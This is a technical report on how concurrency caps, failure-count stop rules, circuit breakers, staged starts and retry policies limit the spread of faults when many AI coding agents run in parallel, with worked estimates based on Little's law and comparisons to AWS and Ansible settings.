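# Concurrency limits and the spread of failure in parallel AI agent workflows

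## What does a concurrency limit do in an agent workflow?

A concurrency limit is a setting that caps how many tasks a program may run at once. Programmers have long used these limits to keep databases and web servers from overloading. Software that runs AI agents in parallel now uses them too. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, such as a file editor, a test runner, or a web search.

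These tools can start many agents from one request. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of agents in a single session. Its main example is the port of Bun, a JavaScript runtime, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port involved roughly 750,000 lines and took eleven days, with hundreds of agents working in parallel and two reviewers on each file. In a run of that size, one mistake can damage a lot of work before a person notices, and the concurrency limit affects how much work is under way when they do.

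The amount of protection the limit gives must mostly be inferred from how the limit works, because there seems to be no published experiment that varies the limit, introduces a fault and counts the damaged tasks.

### A workflow with 200 files

Suppose a software team wants to replace an outdated function in 200 files and gives each file to a separate agent. The orchestrator, which is the program or lead agent that splits up the work and starts the agents, creates 200 tasks. Their instructions are identical except for the file name. Starting many tasks from one point is called fan-out.

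Existing products work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental function in Codex, the company's coding tool, that reads a table, starts one agent per row and fills a single instruction template with that row's values. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the orchestrator can be a short script that the model writes.

Now set the cap, written c, to 16. The workflow then has 16 slots, and a task holds one slot for as long as it runs. Admission is the decision to let a waiting task take a slot. A few lines of code are enough to make that decision, and a small JavaScript project published under the name alexanderop shows them. With the numbers of the example, they work as follows:

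1. A counter of free slots starts at 16.
2. All 200 tasks request a slot. The first 16 get one each, the counter falls to zero, and 16 agents start.
3. The other 184 tasks join a queue.
4. When an agent finishes its file, its task releases the slot. The counter rises to one, the task that has waited longest takes the slot, and the counter falls back to zero.
5. This goes on until the queue is empty. The counter then climbs back to 16 as the last agents finish.

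So the number of tasks started is 16 more than the number finished, up to a maximum of 200. When 50 tasks have finished, 66 have started. The cap limits how many started tasks can be unfinished at once, but all 200 still run.

The counter also doesn't record whether a finished task succeeded. According to Anthropic, when an agent in a parallel batch fails in Claude Code, it leaves an empty value in the list of results and the run continues. If the original instruction was wrong, the workflow will apply it to all 200 files, sixteen at a time, unless a person or a stop rule (which stops new tasks from starting when failures or alerts reach a set level) stops it.

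Products differ in when a slot becomes free. Codex caps the number of open agent threads, and a user can ask it to close completed ones. This suggests that a finished agent may keep its slot until something closes the thread.

### Agents and model requests

A cap on agents is different from a cap on simultaneous model requests. An agent working on a file repeatedly sends the conversation so far to the model, waits for a reply, and then runs whatever tool the reply calls for, such as an edit or a test. The agent counts toward a cap on agents from its first request to its last edit, but counts toward a cap on requests only while it is waiting for a reply.

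The number of active agents can be much larger than the number of simultaneous requests. If agents spend a quarter of their time waiting for the model, 16 simultaneous requests are enough to keep about 64 agents busy (16 ÷ 0.25). A request cap slows agents down but doesn't limit how many are open, so all 200 could be open at once, each with a half-edited file.

It makes sense for the company that serves the model to count requests, because requests load its machines. The number of open agents matters more for the blast radius, which is everything one fault damages before someone contains it, because agents do damage through tools and every open agent has them. This report measures blast radius in affected tasks, meaning tasks whose results or side effects the fault has damaged.

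Claude Code also controls the timing of requests, but does so to save money. When a workflow starts several similar agents at once, the software holds back all but the first until the first agent's reply begins, for at most five seconds by default. The others can then reuse the processing of the opening text they share. The pause does little as a safety check, because the other agents start long before anyone could judge the first one's work.

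### Four other limits

Makers of agent tools use at least four other limits, each of which counts something different. For each limit, the table gives one runaway process that it stops and one that it does not.

| Limit | What it counts | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency limit | Tasks running at the same moment | A script that launches 200 agents in one second and fills the computer's memory | A loop that starts a new agent whenever an old one ends |
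| Total tasks per run | All tasks since the run began | The same loop, once it reaches the ceiling | A wrong instruction for 200 files under a ceiling of 1,000 |
| Requests per minute | Calls to a model or service | An agent that repeats a failing call hundreds of times a minute | A loop that makes one call every ten seconds all night |
| Nesting depth | Levels of agents that start further agents | Agents that each divide their work among new agents, level after level | One orchestrator that starts thousands of agents directly |
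| Token or money budget | The run's consumption | An agent that rereads the same files for hours | One short, cheap command that deletes a shared database |

People most easily confuse limits on requests per minute with limits on tasks running at once, partly because vendors do. The *Rate Limits* page in the documentation for Gumloop, an automation platform, describes concurrency limits, which cap how many workflows and agents can be active at once but not how many can run in a day. The free plan allows two workflow runs at a time.

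The number of tasks a concurrency limit admits per minute depends on how long each task takes. Sixteen slots admit about four tasks a minute when each task takes four minutes, and 480 a minute when each takes two seconds.

Nesting depth needs its own limit because the number of agents grows quickly with each level. If every agent hands its work to ten new agents, one level produces 10 agents, two levels produce 110 in total, and three produce 1,110. With a cap of six concurrent agents, all 1,110 still run, six at a time. OpenAI notes in its documentation that the thread cap "doesn't remove the cost and predictability risks of deeper recursion". Nested agents can also block one another when a parent keeps its slot while it waits for its children.

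A budget depends on the cap in a less obvious way. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, describes a token budget for Codex, with an example limit of one million tokens and reminders as the remainder shrinks. He concedes that no formula predicts consumption perfectly and offers this as a floor for the limit:

budget = expected total tokens + (maximum concurrent threads × maximum tokens per response)

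The second term allows for the response each running agent may still be generating as the total nears the limit. With 16 agents and responses of up to 8,000 tokens each, this is 128,000 tokens. A workflow with a higher concurrency cap therefore needs a looser budget.

Because each limit leaves gaps, some makers combine several. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* lists concurrency controls, timeouts, rate limits, read-only agents, limits on output, built-in delays and manual review for its agent workflows. GitHub runs only one agent job at a time per AI engine, but that cap would not stop a loop in which a workflow opens an issue that triggers another workflow, which opens another issue. The jobs could keep running one after another indefinitely. GitHub prevents this with a separate rule under which actions by its own bot account don't trigger workflows.

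### Default settings in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their documentation during 2026, so their figures need dates.

The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives Claude Code a limit of 16 concurrent agents, or fewer on machines with limited processor cores, and a limit of 1,000 agents in total per run. According to Anthropic, the first limit "bounds local resource use" and the second "prevents runaway loops". A third-party guide, *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, repeated both figures in July. Anthropic's October documentation still mentions agent caps and describes them as a limit on the cost of a runaway script.

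On a small machine, the limit can be far below 16. The alexanderop project uses either 16 or two fewer than the number of processor cores, whichever is smaller, so an eight-core laptop gets a limit of six. Neither this formula nor Anthropic's stated reason is based on how far a fault might spread. The default was chosen to protect the user's computer, so it may not contain faults.

Claude Code also has softer controls. It shows a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens. The 200-file job would trigger this warning immediately. The warning doesn't pause or limit the run, and it doesn't appear in sessions where the user has turned on automatic workflows. A separate size guideline sets a target number of agents for the model, which Anthropic describes as advice rather than a cap.

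OpenAI's June 2026 documentation for Codex gives a default of six open agent threads and a nesting depth of one. At that depth, the main session can start agents, but those agents cannot start their own. OpenAI says it limits depth because a higher value can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out, which uses more tokens, time and local resources.

By September the documentation had changed. OpenAI now calls the setting the maximum number of concurrent threads per session and excludes the main thread from the count. It no longer lists nesting depth among the settings. Its worked examples use limits of eight and six, but it doesn't state the default that Codex selects when the user sets none, so a team that wants a limit of six should set it explicitly.

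OpenAI also recommends starting with parallel tasks that mostly read, such as exploration and testing. It advises more care with tasks that write, because agents that edit code at the same time can conflict. That advice applies to the 200-file job, which is almost entirely writing.

The effect of a cap also depends on the size of each task. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 agents. If the 200 files are split among 30 agents, each agent gets about seven, and 16 slots have more than 100 files in work at once. With one file per agent, they would have 16, so the larger tasks increase the exposure more than sixfold under the same cap.

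### Three kinds of fault

A cap helps to a different degree depending on how one fault comes to affect many tasks.

A common-cause fault is in something that all tasks use, such as a prompt, a tool or a credential. If the instruction in the example wrongly gives the unit of the new function's time limit as seconds instead of milliseconds, every agent will follow it correctly and every file will be wrong, even though the agents never communicate. Separating the agents does not help, because each workspace receives the same instruction. The cap limits how many agents act on the error at once, and so how many more start before somebody stops admission.

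A spreading fault starts in one task and reaches others through outputs, messages or shared state. For example, one agent might write a mistaken description of the new function into a notes file that other agents read. The cap is less effective against this kind of fault because the file remains after the agent that wrote it has finished and released its slot. Even with a cap of one, every later task can read the mistake.

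How easily such a fault spreads depends on how the product lets agents communicate and share files. In Claude Code, ordinary subagents report only to the conversation that started them. Members of an "agent team", an experimental feature that is off by default, message each other directly. Subagents can also work in separate copies of the code, called worktrees, so they never edit the same files, whereas agent teams lack this isolation.

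Parallel agents can exhaust a shared resource even when none of them makes a mistake. For example, 200 agents that each run a test suite against the same small database can crash it. A concurrency limit helps most directly with this kind of failure, because 16 agents open fewer connections and use less memory than 200.

A concurrency limit helps less with resources that run out through total use. The 200 tasks consume about as many tokens at a cap of four as at a cap of 16, so the lower cap can delay the exhaustion of a weekly allowance but not prevent it. What happens then depends on the software. In current versions of Claude Code, a run that reaches the user's subscription limit can pause. When it does, the agents that hit the limit wait for the reset, no new ones start, and the run then continues on its own. In versions before 2.1.271, the affected agents failed.

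### OWASP's category of cascading failures

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025) lists "Cascading Failures", meaning faults that spread, as one of the main security risks of AI agents (entry ASI08). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community under a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance. It released the list in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies.

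OWASP's definition of cascading failures, as quoted by Adversa AI, "focuses on the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". The fault may spread across agents, sessions or workflows, and its effects must go beyond the original breach. Microsoft, whose staff helped review the list, shortens this in *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* to a single fault that propagates into system-wide impact. Snyk's *Cascading Failures* notes that a problem confined to one compromised agent usually belongs under another entry, such as poisoned memory or spoofed messages.

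ASI08 is therefore close to the idea of blast radius, and it does not separate common-cause faults from spreading ones. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* gives the example of a planning agent that hallucinates and issues destructive tasks to several other agents. The bad plan is a common cause of those agents' failures, even if they never communicate with each other, but it is also a fault that has spread from the planner. The term "fan-out" can also cause confusion, because OWASP uses it for the spread of damage and programmers use it for starting tasks.

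Aikido's summary of the entry lists isolation boundaries, rate limits, circuit breakers and testing multi-step plans before deployment as remedies. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* places the circuit breakers between the planning agent and the executing agents, and adds short-lived credentials and tamper-evident logs. Both firms sell security products. Neither list includes a cap on simultaneous tasks. The closest item is the rate limit, which restricts how fast work proceeds.

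A circuit breaker adds a form of stop rule, which the slot counter lacks, by cutting off work when a signal crosses a threshold. Choosing the signal is difficult. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests starting with error rates, call rates, the volume of data accessed, decision frequency and resource use. It warns that generic thresholds produce false alarms or missed detections, because a coding agent and a customer-support agent behave differently when nothing is wrong.

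## How many tasks can one fault reach before it is stopped?

A common-cause fault keeps reaching new tasks until admission stops. The number it reaches depends on how many tasks are running when the fault begins, how fast the orchestrator starts more, and the detection delay D, which is the time until a person or a rule halts admission. The cap controls the number of running tasks and helps set the rate of new starts, but it doesn't shorten D.

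Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for agent workflows. A standard result from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate.

### An estimate from Little's law

The result is Little's law, L = λW. As Wolff (2011) states it in *Little's Law and Related Results*, the average number of customers in a system (L) equals their arrival rate (λ) multiplied by the average time each one spends there (W). Little proved it in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula* for systems whose averages are finite and whose statistical behavior stays the same over time.

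In an agent workflow, the customers are tasks and the system is the set of slots. While every slot is full, the number of tasks in the system equals the cap, c. If a task takes W minutes on average, the orchestrator must start c/W tasks per minute to keep the slots full.

When a fault begins, c tasks are already running. During the D minutes before admission stops, another c × D/W tasks start. This gives:

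affected tasks ≈ c + c × D/W = c(1 + D/W), up to the N tasks in the run

For example, a job updates 200 files, and its instruction gives a time limit in the wrong unit. Each task takes ten minutes, and somebody notices the mistake and stops the run after fifteen. D/W is 1.5, so the number of tasks the fault reaches is 2.5 times the cap. That is about 12 tasks at a cap of 5, 40 at a cap of 16 and 125 at a cap of 50. At a cap of 100 the formula gives 250, so the fault reaches all 200 tasks.

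Faster detection reduces the number of tasks a fault reaches. If somebody stops the 16-slot run after five minutes instead of fifteen, the estimate falls from 40 tasks to 24. Even with instant detection, the fault would reach the 16 tasks that were already running.

This is a simple model, and it depends on several assumptions:

- Every slot stays full. Near the end of a run the queue is empty and fewer tasks are exposed.
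- Every task that runs during the fault is affected. This is too pessimistic when a tool breaks halfway through a run, because some agents will have finished with it.
- Tasks start at an even rate. If 16 tasks start together and each takes exactly ten minutes, the next 16 start at minute ten and none start in the following five minutes. The fault then reaches 32 tasks instead of 40.
- Affected tasks don't damage other tasks, and failed tasks don't get another attempt.
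- D is the same whatever the cap.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Fifty agents produce evidence of a mistake sooner than five do, which should shorten the delay. But a person trying to follow fifty agents may overlook evidence they would have seen among five.

Little's Law is also difficult to apply to a run that lasts an afternoon, because the usual proofs assume a process that runs forever. Little (2011) points this out in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* and proves two theorems for limited periods. *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* recommends treating measurements over a finite interval as estimates with confidence intervals. A team that times its first ten tasks and plugs the average into the formula should expect the right order of magnitude, but shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 40 and 45.

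### When the cap only delays the damage

If nobody stops new tasks from starting, the fault eventually reaches every remaining task, and a lower cap only makes this take longer. If the slots are always full, the last task starts after about W(N/c − 1) minutes. For the 200 files, that is ten minutes at a cap of 100, half an hour at 50, just under two hours at 16, and six and a half hours at 5.

A lower cap gives a person longer to intervene. Given those times, an engineer who checks the run once an hour will catch the mistake partway through at a cap of 16, but will be too late at a cap of 50. If the engineer starts the run in the evening and comes back eight hours later, the mistake will have reached every task, even at a cap of 5.

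A cap also does little when the fault makes tasks fail quickly. Suppose a credential has expired and each agent gives up after ten seconds, so W is ten seconds instead of ten minutes. In fifteen minutes, each slot could get through 90 tasks and start another, so five slots could work through 455. The queue of 200 would run out after about six and a half minutes. Even with a cap of one, 91 tasks would be lost in fifteen minutes.

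The W in the formula is therefore the time a task takes under the fault, which may be very different from its normal length. A cap contains a fault much better when it makes agents hang than when it makes them crash, because stuck agents hold their slots and few new ones start. If the fault stretches each task from ten minutes to an hour, it reaches only about six tasks in the fifteen minutes under a cap of 5.

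An agent that fails quickly, before it edits anything, leaves a gap in the results, and someone can rerun its task with little extra work. But the gap may be hard to see. The example script in Anthropic's workflow documentation removes empty results before it returns the list. A script built the same way could return results for 50 of 200 files, with nothing in the list to show that the other 150 failed.

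Usage limits could cause this kind of failure in Claude Code when it doesn't pause at a subscription limit. It pauses only if the session is interactive and signed in with a subscription, the setting for continuing automatically is on, and the limit resets within 24 hours. A run can wait only twice. If any of these conditions isn't met, Anthropic says, the agent fails instead of waiting. The next agents in the queue would presumably hit the same limit within seconds, so a script that runs overnight without an interactive session could lose the rest of its queue.

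The pause is a simple stop rule, and a strict one, since a single agent that hits the limit halts admission. But it responds only to consumption, so two hundred agents that edit files incorrectly while staying within the allowance will never trigger it.

### Stopping after a number of failures

An orchestrator can stop admitting tasks after a set number of failures, instead of relying on a person to check after fifteen minutes. Suppose it stops at the third failure, and each task that finishes has a 60 percent chance of failing. On average, five tasks must finish to produce three failures.

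At a cap of 5, the orchestrator starts five tasks at once and replaces each of the first four that finish. When the fifth finishes and brings the third failure, the rule stops admission before another task can start. Nine tasks have started by then. In general, if the rule needs k failures and each finished task fails with probability p:

tasks started ≈ c + k/p − 1

At a cap of 50, the same rule fires after 54 tasks have started. The table compares this with the fifteen-minute delay. All figures are calculations for 200 ten-minute tasks.

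| Cap | Tasks affected if somebody stops the run after 15 minutes | Tasks started when the third failure stops the run (p = 0.6) | Time until the last task starts if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 12 | 9 | 6 h 30 min |
| 16 | 40 | 20 | 1 h 55 min |
| 50 | 125 | 54 | 30 min |
| 100 | 200 | 104 | 10 min |

The second formula doesn't depend on how long a task takes. If agents fail after ten seconds instead of ten minutes, the rule reaches its three failures sooner, but it still stops the run after about nine tasks at a cap of 5. With the fifteen-minute delay, the same fault would have used up the whole queue. Counting failures is therefore a better defense than the delay against tasks that fail fast.

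The orchestrator has to apply the rule before it fills the free slot, but in practice it can lag. With a cap of 50 and tasks that fail after ten seconds, five tasks start every second, so a few seconds of lag can affect how many tasks the fault reaches more than the choice of k does.

The formula also assumes failures are easy to see. If only 2 percent of finished tasks visibly fail, it takes about 150 finished tasks to see three failures. By then, 154 tasks have started with a cap of 5, and 199 with a cap of 50. The cap makes little difference in this case because most of the tasks exposed to the fault are the roughly 150 that must finish before three failures are seen.

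The mistaken time limit could be even worse. If the tests don't check the unit, every agent reports success, p is zero and the rule is never triggered. Empty results in Claude Code wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because an agent that makes the wrong edit returns a normal result. According to Anthropic, a call to an agent returns an empty value when somebody stops the agent or when it hits an API error it can't recover from.

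Extra checks can raise p. *Orchestrator hardening primitives* describes how Bernstein, an orchestrator for coding agents, checks for agents that report success without doing anything. Bernstein records the latest commit in the repository before an agent starts and compares it with the latest commit after the agent exits. If the two match, Bernstein asks the agent once to commit its work or explain why no commit was needed. This would catch idle agents but not wrong edits. A second agent could review each edit, but it may approve a wrong one if it receives the same mistaken instruction.

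Sensitive stopping rules also interrupt healthy runs. If 2 percent of tasks fail for ordinary reasons, a run of 200 has four failures on average, and a rule that stops at the third failure would interrupt about three healthy runs in four. If the rule instead requires three failures within a single group of 20 tasks, it would interrupt about 7 percent of them. The choice of period or group over which failures are counted therefore matters as much as the number of failures allowed.

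### Failure thresholds in existing tools

Tools for managing servers and cloud accounts have combined concurrency caps with failure thresholds for years, though none was designed specifically for agents. According to their documentation, the details vary considerably between tools.

AWS Step Functions runs multi-step jobs and can apply one step to every item in a long list. AWS's *Using Map state in Distributed mode for large-scale parallel workloads* describes a cap on parallel work, called MaxConcurrency, and a tolerated failure percentage. If the user leaves the cap unset, Step Functions can process up to 10,000 items in parallel. The tolerated failure percentage is zero by default, so one failure fails the run.

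These defaults do little to protect a 200-item job, because all 200 items can start before the first one has had time to fail. In the formula, k is 1 but c is larger than the whole job. The zero-tolerance rule ensures that the user learns of the failure, but every item may have started by then. AWS adds that more work may run after failures pass the threshold and before the service marks the run as failed.

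Step Functions calculates the failure percentage over all the items in the run. With 200 items and a tolerance of 30 percent, the run continues until the 61st failure. If 60 percent of tasks fail and at most 10 run at once, about 111 tasks will have started by then.

Ansible, a tool that applies the same steps to many servers, calculates the failure percentage over a smaller group. Its `serial` setting divides the servers into batches, and `max_fail_percentage` applies to each batch. In an example from Ansible's *Error handling in playbooks*, each batch has ten servers and the maximum is 30 percent, so a fourth failure in any batch aborts the rest of the run. With the same 60 percent failure rate, the run would stop at the first batch about 95 percent of the time. In those cases, the fault would reach 10 servers instead of about 111 items, although both tools are set to 30 percent.

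Off-by-one mistakes are easy to make with these settings. Ansible stops a run only when failures exceed the set percentage, so a user who wants to stop when two servers in a batch of four fail has to enter 49 rather than 50. AWS's documentation is inconsistent on this point for another service, Systems Manager, which runs maintenance jobs on groups of machines. According to *Control automations at scale*, a threshold of 3 errors stops the job at the fourth error, but a threshold of 10 percent on 50 machines, which is 5 errors, stops it at the fifth.

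Ansible also keeps the cap separate from the batch size, which determines how many servers a fault can reach before a check. *Controlling playbook execution* gives a default cap of five parallel processes, called forks, which limits the load on the controlling computer. Without batches, Ansible runs each step on every server before it begins the next, so a harmful first step would reach all 200 servers, five at a time, before the second step ran anywhere.

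A third approach links the cap to the number of failures. AWS CloudFormation StackSets sets up the same resources in many cloud accounts. In its strict mode, which AWS's *StackSetOperationPreferences* lists as the default, the number of simultaneous deployments starts no higher than the tolerated number of failures plus one. Each failure then lowers that number by one. AWS's *Choose the Concurrency Mode for CloudFormation StackSets* (2026) illustrates this with a tolerance of 5 failures and a maximum of 10 simultaneous deployments. The operation starts with six deployments at a time, drops to three after three failures, and stops at the sixth failure, when no other deployments are running.

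An agent orchestrator could use the same idea by not refilling the slot of a failed task. To stop at the third failure, it would start with three slots and lose one with each failure. At most three tasks could fail, and with p at 0.6 about five would start in all, compared with 54 under a fixed cap of 50. However, a healthy run would also have only three slots, so the 200 files would take about eleven hours instead of forty minutes.

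In soft mode, the alternative, the number of deployments allowed at once stays at ten, and deployments already under way can still fail after the failure threshold is reached. In AWS's example, soft mode makes 15 deployments, of which eight fail, while strict mode makes nine, of which six fail. In a larger example with 1,000 planned deployments, a tolerance of 100 failures and a maximum of 250 deployments at once, strict mode makes 305 deployments before it stops and soft mode makes 500.

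These are AWS's illustrations, not measurements, and the larger one makes strict mode look better than it is. In that example, 20 deployments fail in every strict batch even as the batches shrink, so the failure rate rises from about 20 percent in the first batch to 95 percent in the fifth. In the soft example, the rate stays at 20 percent. At a constant 20 percent, strict mode would also make about 500 deployments before reaching 100 failures, but more slowly. Its advantage is that few deployments are still running when it stops.

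Bernstein also lowers its cap when tasks fail, but it keeps running. According to Bernstein's *Adaptive Parallelism*, the orchestrator removes one slot when more than 20 percent of tasks in the past ten minutes have failed, and restores one after the rate has stayed below 5 percent for two minutes. The default maximum is seven agents, and failures alone can't lower it below three. With three slots, a bad instruction still reaches all 200 files in about eleven hours. Bernstein's other documentation page lists the minimum as one, which would slow the spread but not change the outcome. Bernstein ends a run that reaches its spending limit, but no limit is set by default.

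### Circuit breakers

A plain stop rule leaves open how work should start again. Circuit breakers, which programmers have long used between services that call each other, include an answer. A breaker has three states:

- In the closed state, work passes through as normal while the breaker counts failures.
- When failures reach the threshold, the breaker opens. It then refuses all new work for a set time, such as five minutes.
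- After that time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a small amount of work through as a trial. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes again. If it fails, the breaker reopens and the waiting time starts over.

The names "open" and "closed" come from electrical circuits, so a closed breaker lets work flow. In an agent workflow, the breaker would control whether queued tasks can start, so while it is open they wait even when slots are free.

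This design suits faults that resolve on their own. If the model provider has an outage, the first few agents fail, the breaker opens, and most of the queue waits until a trial agent finds that the service is back.

A wrong instruction doesn't correct itself, though, so each trial sends another agent with real tools to make the same mistake. With a five-minute wait and a ten-minute trial task, a breaker left unattended for eight hours would run 32 trials. If a trial counts as successful whenever the agent reports success, a mistaken report would close the breaker and release the rest of the queue. For faults in prompts or permissions, it is safer to keep the breaker open until a person closes it, or to run the trial on a disposable copy of the files.

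A single breaker for the whole workflow may also stop tasks that could continue, such as file edits when only the web search tool is broken. A separate breaker for each tool would let those tasks continue, but each breaker would count fewer failures and take longer to reach its threshold.

### Cancelling running tasks

Stopping admission does not stop tasks that are already running. With a cap of 50, 49 agents are still running when the third failure stops admission. If they continue and 60 percent of them fail, that adds about 29 failures, for a total of about 32. With a cap of 5, four agents are still running, and the same failure rate brings the total to between five and six. A low cap therefore helps most when the orchestrator lets running tasks finish.

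Systems Manager lets jobs that are already running when the error threshold is reached finish, and AWS acknowledges that some of them may fail as well. AWS advises users who can't accept any errors above the threshold to run one job at a time.

Cancellation avoids some of this damage but can leave work half done. An agent stopped after changing three of a file's five function calls may leave code that doesn't run. This matters little if each agent works in its own copy of the code, which the team can delete, but it matters more if an agent has moved half the records from one database to another. Letting that agent finish could be safer, unless the fault is in the instruction it is following.

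Software can't always cancel a running task. When a Step Functions run fails, the service aborts the work in progress, but according to AWS's *Viewing a Distributed Map Run execution in Step Functions*, users can't stop executions of the "Express" type. In Claude Code, agents' processes may keep running for a while after the user stops a workflow, so they may still make edits after the user sees the word "stopped". Anthropic says the run stays visible in the task panel until the processes exit, and a second stop command signals them again.

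Ansible's `any_errors_fatal` setting is a compromise. When one server fails, the rest of the batch finishes the current step, and then nothing further runs. An agent orchestrator could do the same by letting each agent finish its current tool call and refusing the next one. This would avoid interrupting a command partway and keep the agent from following the bad instruction for another eight minutes.

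### Staged starts

A staged start holds work back until a person or program has checked the results so far, whereas all these rules let work continue until they detect a problem. For the 200 files, the orchestrator might start one task, then five, then 25, then the remaining 169, releasing each group only if the previous one passes a check.

A person can read one changed file carefully, but doing that for 200 isn't practical. If they notice the wrong unit in that one file, the fault has affected only that file, compared with an estimated 40 at a cap of 16 with a fifteen-minute delay. In an ordinary capped run, every extra minute of delay exposes more files. In a staged start, a slow review delays the work but exposes no more files, because nothing new runs between stages.

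Ansible lets users stage a start by listing batch sizes. If they list 1, 5 and 10, every later batch contains up to ten servers. The failure percentage applies to each batch, so the checks continue to the end of the run. With sizes of 1, 5 and 25, the 200 files would take ten batches. Systems Manager automatically sends a job to one machine, waits for it to finish, sends it to two more, and then increases the number exponentially until it reaches the cap. But starting with one machine limits the spread of a fault only if the error threshold is low enough. At a threshold of 3, a failure on the first machine won't stop the job.

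In Claude Code, a script can run a group of agents, wait for all of them to finish and test the results before starting the next group, but it can't pause to ask the user for approval. Anthropic advises users who want to sign off between stages to run each stage as a separate workflow, which would mean four workflows for the 200 files. It also suggests trying a large job on a small slice first, such as one directory, but as a way to estimate cost. Users can set the concurrency cap anywhere from 1 to 256, and a cap of 200 or more would let the whole job start at once. With separate stages, the first run would still be limited to one file and the second to five, whatever the cap.

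Small early stages can miss rare faults. If a fault affects 2 percent of files at random, there is a 53 percent chance that all 31 files in the first three stages will be fine. The workflow would then release the other 169 files with the fault still present.

A rare fault also puts few files at risk. One that affects 2 percent of files would affect three or four of the remaining 169. A fault that affects 60 percent of files has less than a 1 percent chance of getting past the first six, provided that the check can recognize it. Staging is therefore most likely to catch the faults that would damage the most tasks. This is less reassuring when a single failure is severe, for example if one agent in fifty deletes a shared database. Restricting what agents may delete would reduce that risk more than adding stages.

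Teams are also more likely to expose a problem if they choose the first six files to differ in age and size and include one that uses the old function in an unusual way. The first six in alphabetical order may all come from one part of the program and resemble each other.

Some faults appear only later in the run. A credential that expires after an hour won't affect stages that finish in forty minutes. Failure counting still works then. If every later task fails, a rule that stops at the third failure would halt a 16-slot run after about 18 affected tasks. Overload can also stay hidden while one or five agents run their tests against a small database. It may appear in the 25-agent stage, before the main release, if the cap allows that many agents to run at once.

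Faults that appear only after the run has ended are the hardest to catch. For example, a time limit in the wrong unit might cause trouble only when the service is busy, days after all 200 files have passed their checks. A stop rule based on what happens during the run would not catch this. The team might catch it by pausing longer after the first stage, so that the first file runs under real traffic for a few days before they convert the others.

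## What do retries do to a capped workflow?

In the estimates so far, each task gets one attempt. Most software tries again after a failure, because many failures are brief. For example, a request may fail because a connection drops or a busy model provider rejects it, then succeed a few seconds later. But a retry takes up a slot that another task could use and adds load to a service that may already be overloaded. If the orchestrator retries a whole agent, the agent's tools run again on files that the first attempt may have changed.

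### The cost of extra attempts

Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and a task gets at most r attempts. Every task makes a first attempt, a fraction p of them make a second, a fraction p² make a third, and so on. The average number of attempts per task is:

1 + p + p² + … + p^(r−1) = (1 − p^r)/(1 − p)

If p is 0.3 and r is 3, each task takes 1.39 attempts on average, so the 200-file job needs about 278 attempts. With 16 slots and ten minutes per attempt, it takes just under three hours instead of just over two. Throughput in tasks per hour falls to about 72 percent (1 ÷ 1.39) of what it would be if every first attempt succeeded.

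With retries, only about five files fail permanently, compared with 60 without them. Retries don't change the rate at which the slots complete files, because 70 percent of attempts still succeed. The run takes longer because it completes about 195 files instead of 140.

Retries add less overhead when failures are rare. The IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* calculates that one retry raises a service's availability from 99 percent to 99.99 percent but adds some delay.

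Both calculations assume that a second attempt has a fresh chance of success. With an expired credential, every attempt fails, so making three attempts per task produces 600 failures instead of 200 and completes no files. A wrong time limit in the instruction may cause no retries, because every agent reports success.

Retries can also delay a stop rule by lowering the recorded failure rate. In the earlier example, where 60 percent of attempts fail and the cap is 5, a rule that stops admission at the third failure lets about nine tasks start. If each task gets three attempts and the orchestrator counts only tasks that fail all three, the recorded failure rate drops to about 22 percent (0.6³), and about 18 tasks start. An orchestrator can avoid this by counting failed attempts instead of failed tasks.

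### Retries at several layers

Attempts multiply when several layers of software retry the same operation. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in the company's book on running large online services, gives an example with three layers above an overloaded database. Each layer makes up to four attempts, so one user action can produce 64 calls to the database (4 × 4 × 4).

Agent workflows have similar layers. At the bottom, the library that sends requests to the model may retry them. The example settings in Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* allow five attempts when a request times out, exceeds a rate limit or meets a server error. The agent's own loop may then try again, and the orchestrator may restart the agent. If the loop and the orchestrator allow three attempts each, one failing request can become 45 requests.

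A cap on agents doesn't limit this total, because a single agent sends all 45 requests one after another while holding one slot. Sixteen such agents could send 720 requests. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, describes agents that use up their own allowance this way, because each retry after a rate-limit error counts against the same limit.

Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the book, advises retrying only at the layer directly above the failure. If that layer gives up, it returns an error that tells the layers above it not to retry. tianpan.co recommends a total of two or three retries per operation across all layers. If the client library already retries three times, the layers above it should not retry.

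The client library is usually the best place to retry a failed model request, because it repeats only that request and keeps the agent's work. The orchestrator still has to handle failures the library can't fix, such as a crashed agent process. A language model may also repeat a failing tool call itself, so the retry limit needs to be in the code that runs the tools, where the model can't bypass it.

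### Keeping or releasing the slot

A task usually waits before it retries. While it waits, it can keep its slot or release it to another task, and this choice affects how quickly a fault reaches new tasks.

In the expired credential example with a cap of 5, each attempt fails after ten seconds. Suppose each task now gets three attempts, with a wait of one minute before the second and two minutes before the third. If tasks keep their slots while they wait, each one occupies a slot for three and a half minutes but works for only 30 seconds. If they release their slots, the orchestrator can start other tasks during the waits.

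| During the wait, the task | Attempts per minute | Tasks the fault reaches in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| keeps its slot | about 4 | about 26 |
| releases its slot and returns to the front of the queue | up to 30 | at least 150 |
| releases its slot and returns to the back of the queue | 30 | all 200, in under seven minutes |

The calculated difference is large. Without retries, this fault would also run through the whole queue in under seven minutes. Tasks that wait in their slots slow the fault down because they leave no room for new tasks. They also put about one-seventh as much load on the failing service.

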